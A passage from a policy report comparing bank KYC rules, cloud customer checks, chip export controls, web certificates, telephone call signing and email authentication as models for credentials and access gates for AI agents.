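Arbel and colleagues cite the US customer identification rule for banks when they compare thin identity with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The rule's current text, in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires each bank to have a written identification programme suited to its size and business. Before opening an account, the bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. US customers must give a taxpayer number, but foreign customers can give a passport number instead.

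The bank then verifies these details and may do so within a reasonable time after opening the account. It can look at documents, such as a person's passport or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also compare the details with a public database or check references with other banks. The standard is "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", so a careful bank can be deceived without breaking the rule.

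A bank must also decide in advance what to do when it can't verify someone. It may refuse to open the account, allow limited use while it keeps checking, or close an account it has already opened. Similarly, an access gate could refuse an AI agent or reduce its access. The bank must also check customers' names against government lists of suspected terrorists and keep their identifying details for five years after the account closes.

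A company's name may reveal little about who profits from it. A neighbouring regulation in the eCFR therefore requires banks to keep information about a corporate customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. These are usually anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. If five people own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company.

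The same regulation requires banks to keep monitoring accounts and to report suspicious transactions. Suppose the laboratory normally pays salaries and buys equipment, and then sends $400,000 to a newly formed company abroad at three in the morning. The bank's software should flag the payment, and an employee should investigate. If the payment still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of noticing it. A report may arrive soon enough to help a two-year money-laundering investigation, but it would come too late to stop an AI agent that finishes an attack in an hour.

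### What the checks cost and achieve

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined compliance costs at 11 banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Compliance cost the three smallest banks about 2% of their operating expenses each, and the three largest less than 1% each. Some banks drop customers who would need expensive checks. Small cloud companies would probably also spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large ones, because writing procedures and training staff costs nearly as much for a hundred customers as for a thousand.

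Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of the benefits. It estimates that anti-money-laundering rules as a whole affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than 100 times the money that authorities recover.

This percentage depends on an estimate of worldwide criminal income, which nobody can measure directly. Levi, Reuter and Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that there had been very little serious evaluation of whether the rules work. But only a very large error in the income estimate would change Pol's conclusion about recovered money. Even if criminals make only a third of what he assumed, the share recovered is still below 0.3%.

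Treating recovered money as the only benefit is more misleading, because the rules may also deter people from laundering money through banks, and they give investigators records to work with. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of personnel reported using banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey does not show how many of those investigations would have failed without the reports. Pol's figure also covers the whole system, including monitoring and confiscation, so it can't show how much the identity check contributes.

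There is better evidence on how easily criminals can get a respectable-looking identity. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A criminal who used one of these firms would own a genuine registered company, so an issuer of agent credentials that only checked the company register would find nothing wrong.

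The banking evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that identity checks help investigators, but much less to the claim that they keep criminals out. It also suggests caution about extending the checks very widely. Hadfield and colleagues consider broader KYC requirements as a way to stop rogue agents from accumulating money, but think these would be onerous and hard to apply effectively or uniformly. They would rather start by having AI companies train agents to avoid unregulated currencies without human authorisation.

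### Why customers repeat the checks at every bank

A company that opens accounts at five banks generally has to provide much the same documents five times. Each bank has to form its own belief about the customer's identity, and its regulator can fine it if its identification programme is poor. Every bank accepts a passport as evidence, but the first bank's conclusion about the customer is usually of no use to the second.

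The US rule allows a bank to rely on another financial institution's check of a customer they share, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances (eCFR). The other institution must have its own anti-money-laundering duties and a federal regulator. It must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has carried out its anti-money-laundering programme and will perform the agreed checks.

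The contract is a serious obstacle to portability. If 50 banks all wanted to rely on one another, they would need 1,225 contracts, one for each pair. Banks that compete for customers also have little reason to sign, because a bank that shares its identity checks makes it easier for customers to leave. With a common trust list, 50 cloud companies could rely on just 50 agreements, one between each company and the body that runs the list.

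Most of the issuers proposed for agents would not qualify under this provision because they have no federal regulator. Northern Credentials, the issuer in the chip example, is not a regulated financial institution, so a bank could not rely on its check. The bank could hire Northern Credentials to carry out the check, but would remain responsible for the result. A law on agent credentials would need to create some supervision of issuers before it could reasonably let operators rely on their checks.

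When a bank relies on another institution's identity check, the law also has to settle who is responsible if that check was wrong. Under US regulators' guidance, the relying bank is not held responsible if it met all the conditions for reliance. The international standard, set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), leaves final responsibility with the relying bank. Because a bank under the FATF standard still bears all the risk of a wrong check, a cautious one may repeat the check and give up the work it would have saved.

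A cloud company would reason in the same way. Suppose the laboratory uses 12 cloud companies and each spends $200 on a thorough check of it, for a total of $2,400. An issuer could do the check once and charge $600, including insurance against its own mistakes, and the laboratory and its suppliers would still save $1,800. But if the law holds each cloud company responsible for the issuer's mistakes, many will also do their own checks, and most of the saving will disappear.

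Even if a company could rely fully on another company's identity check, it would still have to do the rest of the process itself. The US rule requires each bank to consider its own types of account, location and customer base, and a bank that accepts another bank's identity check must still monitor its own transactions. Similarly, a cloud company could accept another company's finding that a laboratory exists, but it would still have to decide whether to give the laboratory access to a thousand chips.

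### Customer checks for cloud companies

The US government first proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies because foreign hackers were renting American servers, which made their traffic look domestic and gave investigators few clues about who they were. In a January 2021 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", the renting of computing power, storage and networks over the internet.

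In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer identification rules for AI. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify customers who use enough of it to develop a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. They would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that this would allow more precise control than restrictions on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time, while a chip seller can do neither after delivery.

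They proposed a threshold that the government would set with industry's help and adjust as the technology changed, so that ordinary customers would not face the checks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a provisional figure of 10²⁶ operations for reports about foreign customers who train large models. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a thousand of them would need more than three years to reach that figure. The laboratory's two-week order comes to about 1% of it.

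A threshold that high is sensible for spotting a new frontier model, but a credential requirement for AI agents would need a much lower one, because running copies of an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

Biden's order also extended the planned identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) published a proposed rule to carry out both orders. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign people and organisations that opened or held accounts. A company would have had to learn something about every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

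The core of the proposal was a written customer identification programme, like a bank's. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to collect, verify and keep identifying information about foreign customers. They would also have had to report to the Commerce Department on how they ran their programmes and on transactions with foreign customers who trained large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that handles export controls, said the proposal would also let the government restrict malicious foreign users' access to American cloud services.

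Industry groups objected to the proposal's details and to its basic idea. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal did not coherently define which products it covered or explain clearly enough what a compliant programme would involve. It also complained that the proposal did not account for which companies have access to customers' information. If a customer buys through a reseller, for example, the company that owns the machines may never learn the customer's name. An operator that receives an agent's order through several intermediaries would have the same problem.

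The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the programme would do little to deter attackers because it relied on them to tell the truth about who and where they were, and criminals could easily falsify or hide their identities. It also said the checks would draw effort away from better defences. The objection about false identities is stronger for small purchases than for large ones. A false name may be enough to rent a server for $5 a month, but a criminal who wants $840,000 of computing power also has to explain where the money comes from, and a careful supplier can check that explanation against bank and company records.

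No final version of the proposal is known. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted or finalised, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which undermined the part of the proposal about AI training. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the same time, so the department could still return to the identity checks. The proposal is easy to confuse with a draft rule on permits for AI chip exports worldwide, which the department withdrew in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

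### Chip exports and remote access

Customer checks for AI computing have since become law in a narrower form, through export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but its rules on renting them were less clear. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented time on them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand met Chinese companies' demand for rented chips.

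The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, with comments accepted until 19 January 2027. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

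"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chips' computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100 chips. A Malaysian data centre that rented a thousand H100s to a Chinese company would exceed the limit, at about 16 million units. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since an earlier rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

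The threshold also covers "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A data centre company therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting one connected cluster between two buildings. But a Chinese company that rented 600 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres would apparently stay below the limit at both, as long as neither had other customers that counted towards it.

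Exporters that supply data centres have to find out about the data centres' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. WilmerHale reads the rule more strictly and says the exporter is presumed to know of a violation in that case.

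This rule is the closest current US law comes to an access gate, because missing information about the people behind a purchase is itself a reason to hold it up. But the seller applies the test to a data centre that wants to buy chips, and the main question about the data centre's customers is where they and their parent companies are headquartered. If Calder Laboratory is an independent British company, the rule would not stop it from renting a thousand chips, and the data centre would not have to ask whether an AI agent had placed the order.

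The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre that has served permitted customers starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a restricted company, whoever controls the chips must get a licence. WilmerHale notes that this can include an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. An identity check at the time of purchase would miss later changes in who a data centre serves.

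A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. For the first five countries, a recipient with US headquarters or a US parent is exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. The reports must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any other end users, so the government has a record of identities even when it does not have to approve the sale.

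Courts may still reject parts of the rule. The bureau previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has legal authority for the whole rule, since the bureau had supported a bill to expand that authority. The bureau also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim open to challenge.

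That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and impose penalties, according to Wise (2026) in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not yet approved it at the start of December. JPMorgan thinks enforcing it might require Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

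Congress may achieve a similar result another way. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Tracking can show that a chip is still in Singapore, but not who is using it remotely.

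Nvidia will not sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It had warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. This supports the argument that businesses will refuse customers they expect to be liable for, although Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure at the time.

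### Banks, cloud companies and access gates compared

The table compares the US bank rule, the 2024 proposal for cloud companies and the kind of agent credential the laboratory would use. Only the bank rule is in force.

| | Bank KYC | Cloud KYC (2024 proposal) | Agent credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified? | The account holder and, for a company, its main owners | Foreign account holders | The principal and the agent acting for it |
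| When? | Before the account opens, with verification soon afterwards | When the account opens and while the customer keeps it | When the issuer creates the credential, and again at each gate |
| Who does the check? | The bank | The cloud company or its foreign reseller | The issuer checks the principal, and the operator checks the credential |
| Is the result portable? | Only under a contract with another regulated institution | No, each company would run its own programme | Yes, among operators that trust the issuer |
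| What is monitored afterwards? | Transactions, with reports of suspicious ones | Foreign customers' training of large AI models | Whether the credential is still valid and the agent stays within its authority |
| Who is punished? | The bank for a poor programme, and customers who commit fraud | The cloud company for failing to comply | The principal for harm under ordinary law; some proposals would add operators that skip the check |

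The agent credential seems the most portable of the three partly because it is still only a design. If legislators copied the bank rule's conditions for relying on another institution's identity checks, operators would need a contract with every issuer, and credentials would be much less portable than their designers hope. Banks also monitor better, because they look for unusual payments even when the customer is authorized to make them, while a gate that checks only permissions would let unusual but permitted actions through.

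### What a credential adds when the customer is known

Suppose a cloud company has checked who directs and owns Calder Laboratory, and the laboratory has paid its bills for three years. The laboratory now runs five agents that share one account. When one of them orders a thousand chips, the cloud company knows from its know-your-customer (KYC) checks whom to bill, but not which agent placed the order or whether the laboratory had allowed that agent to do so.

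Customer identification at banks has a similar gap when people act for companies. The US rule requires a bank to obtain information about the individuals with authority over a company's account only for some higher-risk accounts, and only if the bank can't verify the company in other ways. AI companies that vet users of their most capable models also mostly want to know who is behind an account.

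An agent credential would supply the missing details. If the order came from the agent that schedules laboratory equipment, the cloud company could refuse it because that agent's mandate does not include renting chips, even though the customer is genuine and can pay. If the order went through and the laboratory later denied authorising it, the signed mandate would be useful evidence of whether it had.

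Hadfield and colleagues would also have an agent's registered profile include technical details that an ordinary customer file would not contain. An "agent bill of materials" would list the models the agent uses, the evaluations they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. If a model turned out to have a dangerous fault, a cloud company could find and suspend its customers' agents that used it.

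The cloud company may not need an outside issuer for a customer it already knows. It could record the laboratory's public key when it opens the account and then accept mandates that the laboratory signs for its own agents. This would cost much less than a universal registry and would still show which agent acted and under what authority. The laboratory would have to repeat the arrangement with each new cloud company, so an outside issuer would be most useful for a new customer's first order.

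## Comparison with access control, web certificates, telephone calls and email

Organisations already control what people and programs may do on their own computers. An access gate for AI agents has a problem more like that of the web, the telephone network and email, because anyone in the world can ask to connect.

### Access control inside an organisation

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns the roles to people or programs. Calder Laboratory might let its purchasing officers place orders of up to $10,000. If the administrator gives the purchasing agent that role, the agent can place such orders until the administrator takes the role away. The laboratory can easily list who holds which role, but everyone in a role has the same powers, whatever they are working on.

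Attribute-based access control uses facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. The laboratory could let a program read a patient's scan only if the program belongs to the study that collected the scan and the patient's consent is still in force. One such rule can replace dozens of roles, but it will give the wrong decision if the consent record is out of date.

Zero-trust access control drops the old assumption that anything inside an organisation's network is safe. When a researcher in the laboratory opens the scan archive, it still checks her login and whether her laptop has its security updates. An intruder who gets onto the network through a badly protected printer therefore gains much less.

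All these methods normally start from a list of known parties. Someone has to enrol the researcher, her laptop and the agent before any rule can apply to them. Enrolling software is already a lot of work. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, such as service accounts and keys, which found 144 for every human identity.

A cloud company can't assign roles in advance to customers it has never met, so a purely role-based system would reject every new customer. Attribute-based control adapts best, because a rule can admit any agent whose principal has passed a check by a listed issuer, even if the agent has no account. This requires an outside issuer and a reason to trust it, which ordinary access control doesn't provide.

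### Vetting for supercomputers and cyber tools

Public supercomputing centres admit strangers, but slowly. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which runs the Frontier supercomputer, a researcher first proposes a project. If the centre approves it, the project gets an allocation of computing time and a principal investigator who is responsible for its use. Each user applies for a personal account, the user's institution signs an agreement with the laboratory, and users generally must prove their identity before logging in.

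The centre also learns what the computing time is for, which a cloud company would not learn from an identity credential. If a project approved for climate modelling starts guessing passwords, staff can compare that activity with the proposal. But the centre can ask for proposals because it gives its computing time away and loses no income when it refuses someone. A cloud company that spent three weeks reviewing an order would probably lose the sale.

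Careful vetting of users doesn't protect against stolen logins. In May 2020, intruders used the stolen logins of vetted users to get into supercomputers in several European countries, and mined cryptocurrency on some of the machines. Britain's national supercomputing service, ARCHER, went offline, and its users had to replace their passwords and keys.

AI companies have begun to vet users who want help with computer security, because defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things. OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At its launch, individuals could verify their identity to use OpenAI's models for riskier security work, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Verified users still had to follow rules against stealing data or testing other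 people's systems without permission.

This kind of programme checks the person behind an account but may do little to control the agent that person then runs. AI companies don't automatically accept each other's approvals, so the engineer may have to go through the process several times.

### Web certificates and DigiNotar

When a browser opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to that web address. The browser checks that the address matches, that the certificate hasn't expired and that the server holds the private key. It also checks that the signature traces back to a certificate authority (the web's equivalent of an issuer) on a trust list that comes with the browser or operating system. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning in place of the site. Users can click past some of these warnings,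 but a site can instruct browsers not to allow it.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main trust lists, and their browsers account for nearly all web use. An online shop whose certificate failed in Google's Chrome would lose most of its visitors that day, so website owners have little choice but to follow the browser makers' certificate rules. The browser makers could also enforce these rules without a statute, and they wouldn't lose sales by doing so because websites don't pay them for visits.

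Getting a web certificate used to cost money and take some technical work. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015. In 2018 Chrome started labelling every site without encryption "Not secure". The label would have been much harder on small sites if free certificates hadn't already been available. Requiring credentials for AI agents would probably also be much harder on small businesses if free credentials weren't available first.

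One bad issuer can undermine a whole trust list, as happened with DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that all the major browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, who saw no warning because the signature was valid. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses.

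DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and cancelled some of the false certificates, but it didn't tell the public or the browser makers. The attack became public in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning in Chrome. The browser had a built-in list of acceptable issuers for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Most other websites had no such protection. Any certificate authority that browsers trusted could vouch for any address, so a bank that had chosen its own issuer carefully was still exposed to a break-in at DigiNotar.

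The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. The removal affected honest customers, including the Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for public services. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give officials time to replace the certificates. An operator that dropped a large issuer of agent credentials would also affect that issuer's honest customers.

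The most useful repair was a public record of certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A similar log would help Calder Laboratory discover that an issuer had given a fraudster a credential in the laboratory's name. Browser makers have also become stricter with issuers that have not suffered a break-in. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large, long-established issuer, after Entrust had repeatedly failed to follow the rules for years. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so Entrust's customers did not face a sudden shutdown.

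Criminals can still get valid certificates without breaking into anything. An ordinary certificate shows only that the applicant controls a web address, and a criminal can buy an address that looks like a bank's. Some certificates also name a company that the issuer has checked. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the name of a well-known payments firm based in another state. He then obtained a certificate in that name without forging anything, and spent less than $200 in total. Browser makers later stopped displaying the company's name beside the address, partly because users rarely noticed it.

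The company number in an agent credential would help expose this trick, because the software that checks the credential can compare numbers reliably. The credential should also state which company register issued the number.

### How phone companies sign calls

The closest legal precedent for an access gate is a US rule that phone companies must refuse calls from providers not listed in a government database. The rule works alongside STIR/SHAKEN, a call-signing system meant to stop callers from displaying false numbers.

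*Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, explains how phone companies sign calls. The company that puts a call onto the network signs a short statement containing the caller's number, its own identity and a grade. The grade is A if the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number, B if it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and C if it has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

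To sign calls, a company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. It must first obtain a token, and to qualify for one it must file a revenue form with the FCC, have a company code and appear in the database. The FCC complains that none of this involves checking whether the applicant is a legitimate business. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, counted more than 1,900 authorised companies at the end of 2025. They pay between $450 and $97,500 a year, depending on their size.

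In 2019, Congress required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls, generally by June 2021. More than five years after that deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use the firm's software, put the signed share at 54.8%. That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. The signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, and some companies still use older equipment. Signing is much more common between the largest US providers, where TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls, found that 84% of traffic was signed and verified in the first half of 2025.

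Robocalls, which are automated or prerecorded calls, often have valid signatures too. TransNexus reports the robocall rate for each grade. Multiplying each rate by the number of calls in that grade gives a rough estimate of how robocalls divide between the grades.

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade | Estimated share of all robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 17% |
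| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 7% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 20% |
| No grade reported | 52.5% | About 3.5% | 57% |

On these figures, about 43% of robocalls had a graded signature. The share of robocalls that were signed may be higher, because TransNexus counts more signed calls than it reports grades for. An A-grade call was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, so the grade is useful evidence. But a company that accepted only A-grade calls would have refused about two-thirds of all calls, most of them wanted, and still let through a sixth of the robocalls.

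Some robocalls are legal, such as a pharmacy's reminder to collect a prescription, but the FCC quotes an industry filing that found 48% of illegal calls had an A. It also cites the American Bankers Association's analysis of 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

### Why valid signatures reach bad callers

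Phone companies often don't know enough about their callers to grade them properly. A business may get its numbers from one company and make its calls through another, which can't easily tell whether the business has a right to the numbers. When a call comes through a reseller, the company that signs it may know the reseller but not the reseller's customer.

Some telephone companies vouch for a customer's right to use a number without checking it. Lingo Telecom gave an A-level attestation, the highest, to 3,978 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. An issuer of agent credentials would make the same mistake if it accepted a principal's unsupported description of itself.

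Carriers also often give wrong grades through carelessness. TNS figures in the FCC's paper show that some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers did so for 57%. The FCC nevertheless believes that dishonest phone companies inside the system are the main cause of wrong grades. TransNexus found that 71% of signed calls had an A at the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls in their signed traffic.

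STI-GA can revoke a company's token, but it has told the FCC that it has not permanently revoked any on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. In 2025, 99 companies lost their tokens for not paying and another 99 for not supplying the data. Only seven faced revocation because the FCC had removed them from its database. STI-GA contacted some companies about wrong grades and says they corrected the problem. The FCC thinks STI-GA relies on an overly formal complaints process and may be too forgiving.

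To the FCC's knowledge, STI-GA has also never suspended or removed a certification authority, although FCC staff have heard that a few authorities issue certificates to a disproportionate number of the companies that misuse grades. Browser makers treated Entrust much more harshly. This may be partly because phone companies govern and fund STI-GA, while browser makers don't depend on certificate authorities for income. A trust list for agent credentials would need a supervisor that could afford to expel a paying member.

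Cross-border recognition has also been slow. Before STI-GA accepts another country's system, it reviews the system's policies and has an outside agency run background checks on the people who set it up. At the end of 2025, STI-GA expected at least one application in 2026.

### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. Every company that carries calls must file details of its business, state how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN and describe what it does to prevent illegal robocalls. Other companies may accept calls directly from a company only if its filing appears in the database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings.

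For telephone calls, government regulation takes the place of the market power that browser makers have on the web. A small phone company can't lawfully ignore the rule and earn money from the traffic its competitors refuse. Carriers can look up a provider's name instead of having to judge each provider themselves.

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct faulty filings or explain why they should not be removed. It removed 185 companies on 6 August 2025 and announced later that month that it was removing more than 1,200 others. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the total since January 2025 had passed 1,400 by November 2026. Most removals were therefore part of a single effort to remove companies with faulty filings, so the total does not show how many companies were caught making illegal calls.

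More recent removals have been few and more closely tied to conduct. In June 2026 the FCC (2026) cut off SK Teleco, which had transmitted robocalls impersonating Walmart. In September the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies for breaking robocall rules. On 13 November it removed eight more that had failed to answer requests to trace suspicious calls, which companies have 24 hours to answer. Other carriers had two days to block those eight, while SK Teleco's direct partners had up to 30 days to block it.

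A company removed from the database can still get back in through another filing. When STI-GA compared the FCC's list of more than 2,000 faulty filings with its own members, it found only 52 possible matches. Some of these companies had a second filing under the name of an owner or affiliate, and others soon filed again. The FCC also suspects that people create dummy filings for businesses that don't yet operate, so that a removed company can quickly restart under a new name.

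In July 2026 the FCC proposed letting its staff hold back a suspicious filing before it appears. Staff could look for a shared address, telephone number or owner, or for a robocall plan copied from another company. The FCC also asked whether companies should supply a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would have its own reason to check the applicant, a court-ordered fine would be easier to collect, and a removed company would need a new letter each time it filed under a new name. The FCC suggested that companies with three years in business might be exempt. The letter of credit is similar to Werbach's idea of a bond for agents, and a large criminal operation could treat the cost of either as a business expense.

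It is hard to tell how much the database has reduced robocalls. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reported nearly 24% fewer robocalls than in October 2024. But the decline began after April, months before the August removals, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 was still slightly up. The decline may be partly due to other enforcement, or to callers switching to text messages.

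Relying on the database can also delay honest companies. During the 2025 US government shutdown, the FCC databases used to check applicants were unavailable or out of date, so STI-GA's administrator stopped authorising new companies until the government reopened. An access gate that relied on a public registry might likewise turn away every new customer during a shutdown while still serving existing ones.

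### Email from bulk senders

Email uses three linked checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as calderlab.example, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send mail for that domain. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature that the receiver can check against a key published by the domain. DMARC checks whether the domain that passed either check matches the one in the visible "From" address. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

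Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required all three from bulk senders. Google applies the rule to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It counts all mail from the same main domain together, so senders can't avoid the rule by splitting their mail between subdomains, though a spammer can still buy more domains.

Google introduced the penalties gradually, first returning temporary errors for some of the mail that broke the rules, then rejecting a portion of it from April 2024. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. An organisation can also start DMARC with a setting that asks receivers to take no action, which gives it time to find forgotten systems that send mail in its name. An operator could introduce an access gate in the same way, with several months of warnings before it refused anyone.

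Google and Yahoo could enforce this because so many people use their mailboxes. A business can't reach all its customers if it leaves out everyone with a Gmail address. The two companies also lose little by refusing the mail, since bulk senders generally don't pay them to deliver it and their users want less spam. Microsoft added similar requirements for its consumer mailboxes in 2025.

Google said that Gmail users were sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. But there is no sign in worldwide spam figures that spammers gave up. The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024, slightly more than in 2023. That figure covers all mail sent, including the spam that filters kept out of people's inboxes, which was most of it.

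A spammer can buy a domain, publish the three records and send authenticated spam the same day. Google and Yahoo therefore also require bulk senders to let people unsubscribe with one click and to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Authentication makes the complaint limit practical, because the mailbox company can link complaints to a domain that the sender can't easily deny using. A new domain has no good reputation yet, so its mail may go to the spam folder until it earns one.

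### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

One difference is that a cloud company would have to refuse a paying customer, while browser makers and mailbox companies refuse people who don't pay them. Phone companies are more like cloud companies because they earn money from carrying calls, and they needed a legal duty to refuse them. Their experience is a better guide for cloud companies than the success of Chrome and Gmail with voluntary refusal.

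The harmful party's choice of supplier matters even more. A phishing site has to reach victims through the browsers they already use, and a spammer has to reach their existing mailboxes, but an agent that wants a thousand chips can use any supplier that has them. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refused agents without credentials, honest principals would be under strong pressure to get credentials, but a harmful agent would need only one other seller with enough chips. Operators of control systems are in a stronger position, because an attacker who wants to delete a particular hospital's machines has to get into the system that controls them. A single operator's refusal can therefore protect that hospital whatever its competitors do.

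Identity checks also work best when the danger is impersonation. A web certificate solves most of the problem for a bank's customer, because the harm comes from sending a password to an impostor. A cloud company that confirms an agent belongs to Calder Laboratory still faces much of the risk. Call authentication has partly the same weakness. As the FCC notes, it shows whether a number is false but often not who is calling, and a call can be dishonest even when the caller's real name is known.

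Email and telephone companies can learn from many small harms. If a sender delivers 100,000 messages and 400 people complain, the mailbox company can act on that 0.4% complaint rate before the next 100,000. But an agent might only ever place one large order. There may be no complaints until the chips have been used to cause harm, and a two-day deadline for blocking would be far too long. Reputation could still help with small, frequent orders, but a careful attacker could build a good record on those and then place a large one.

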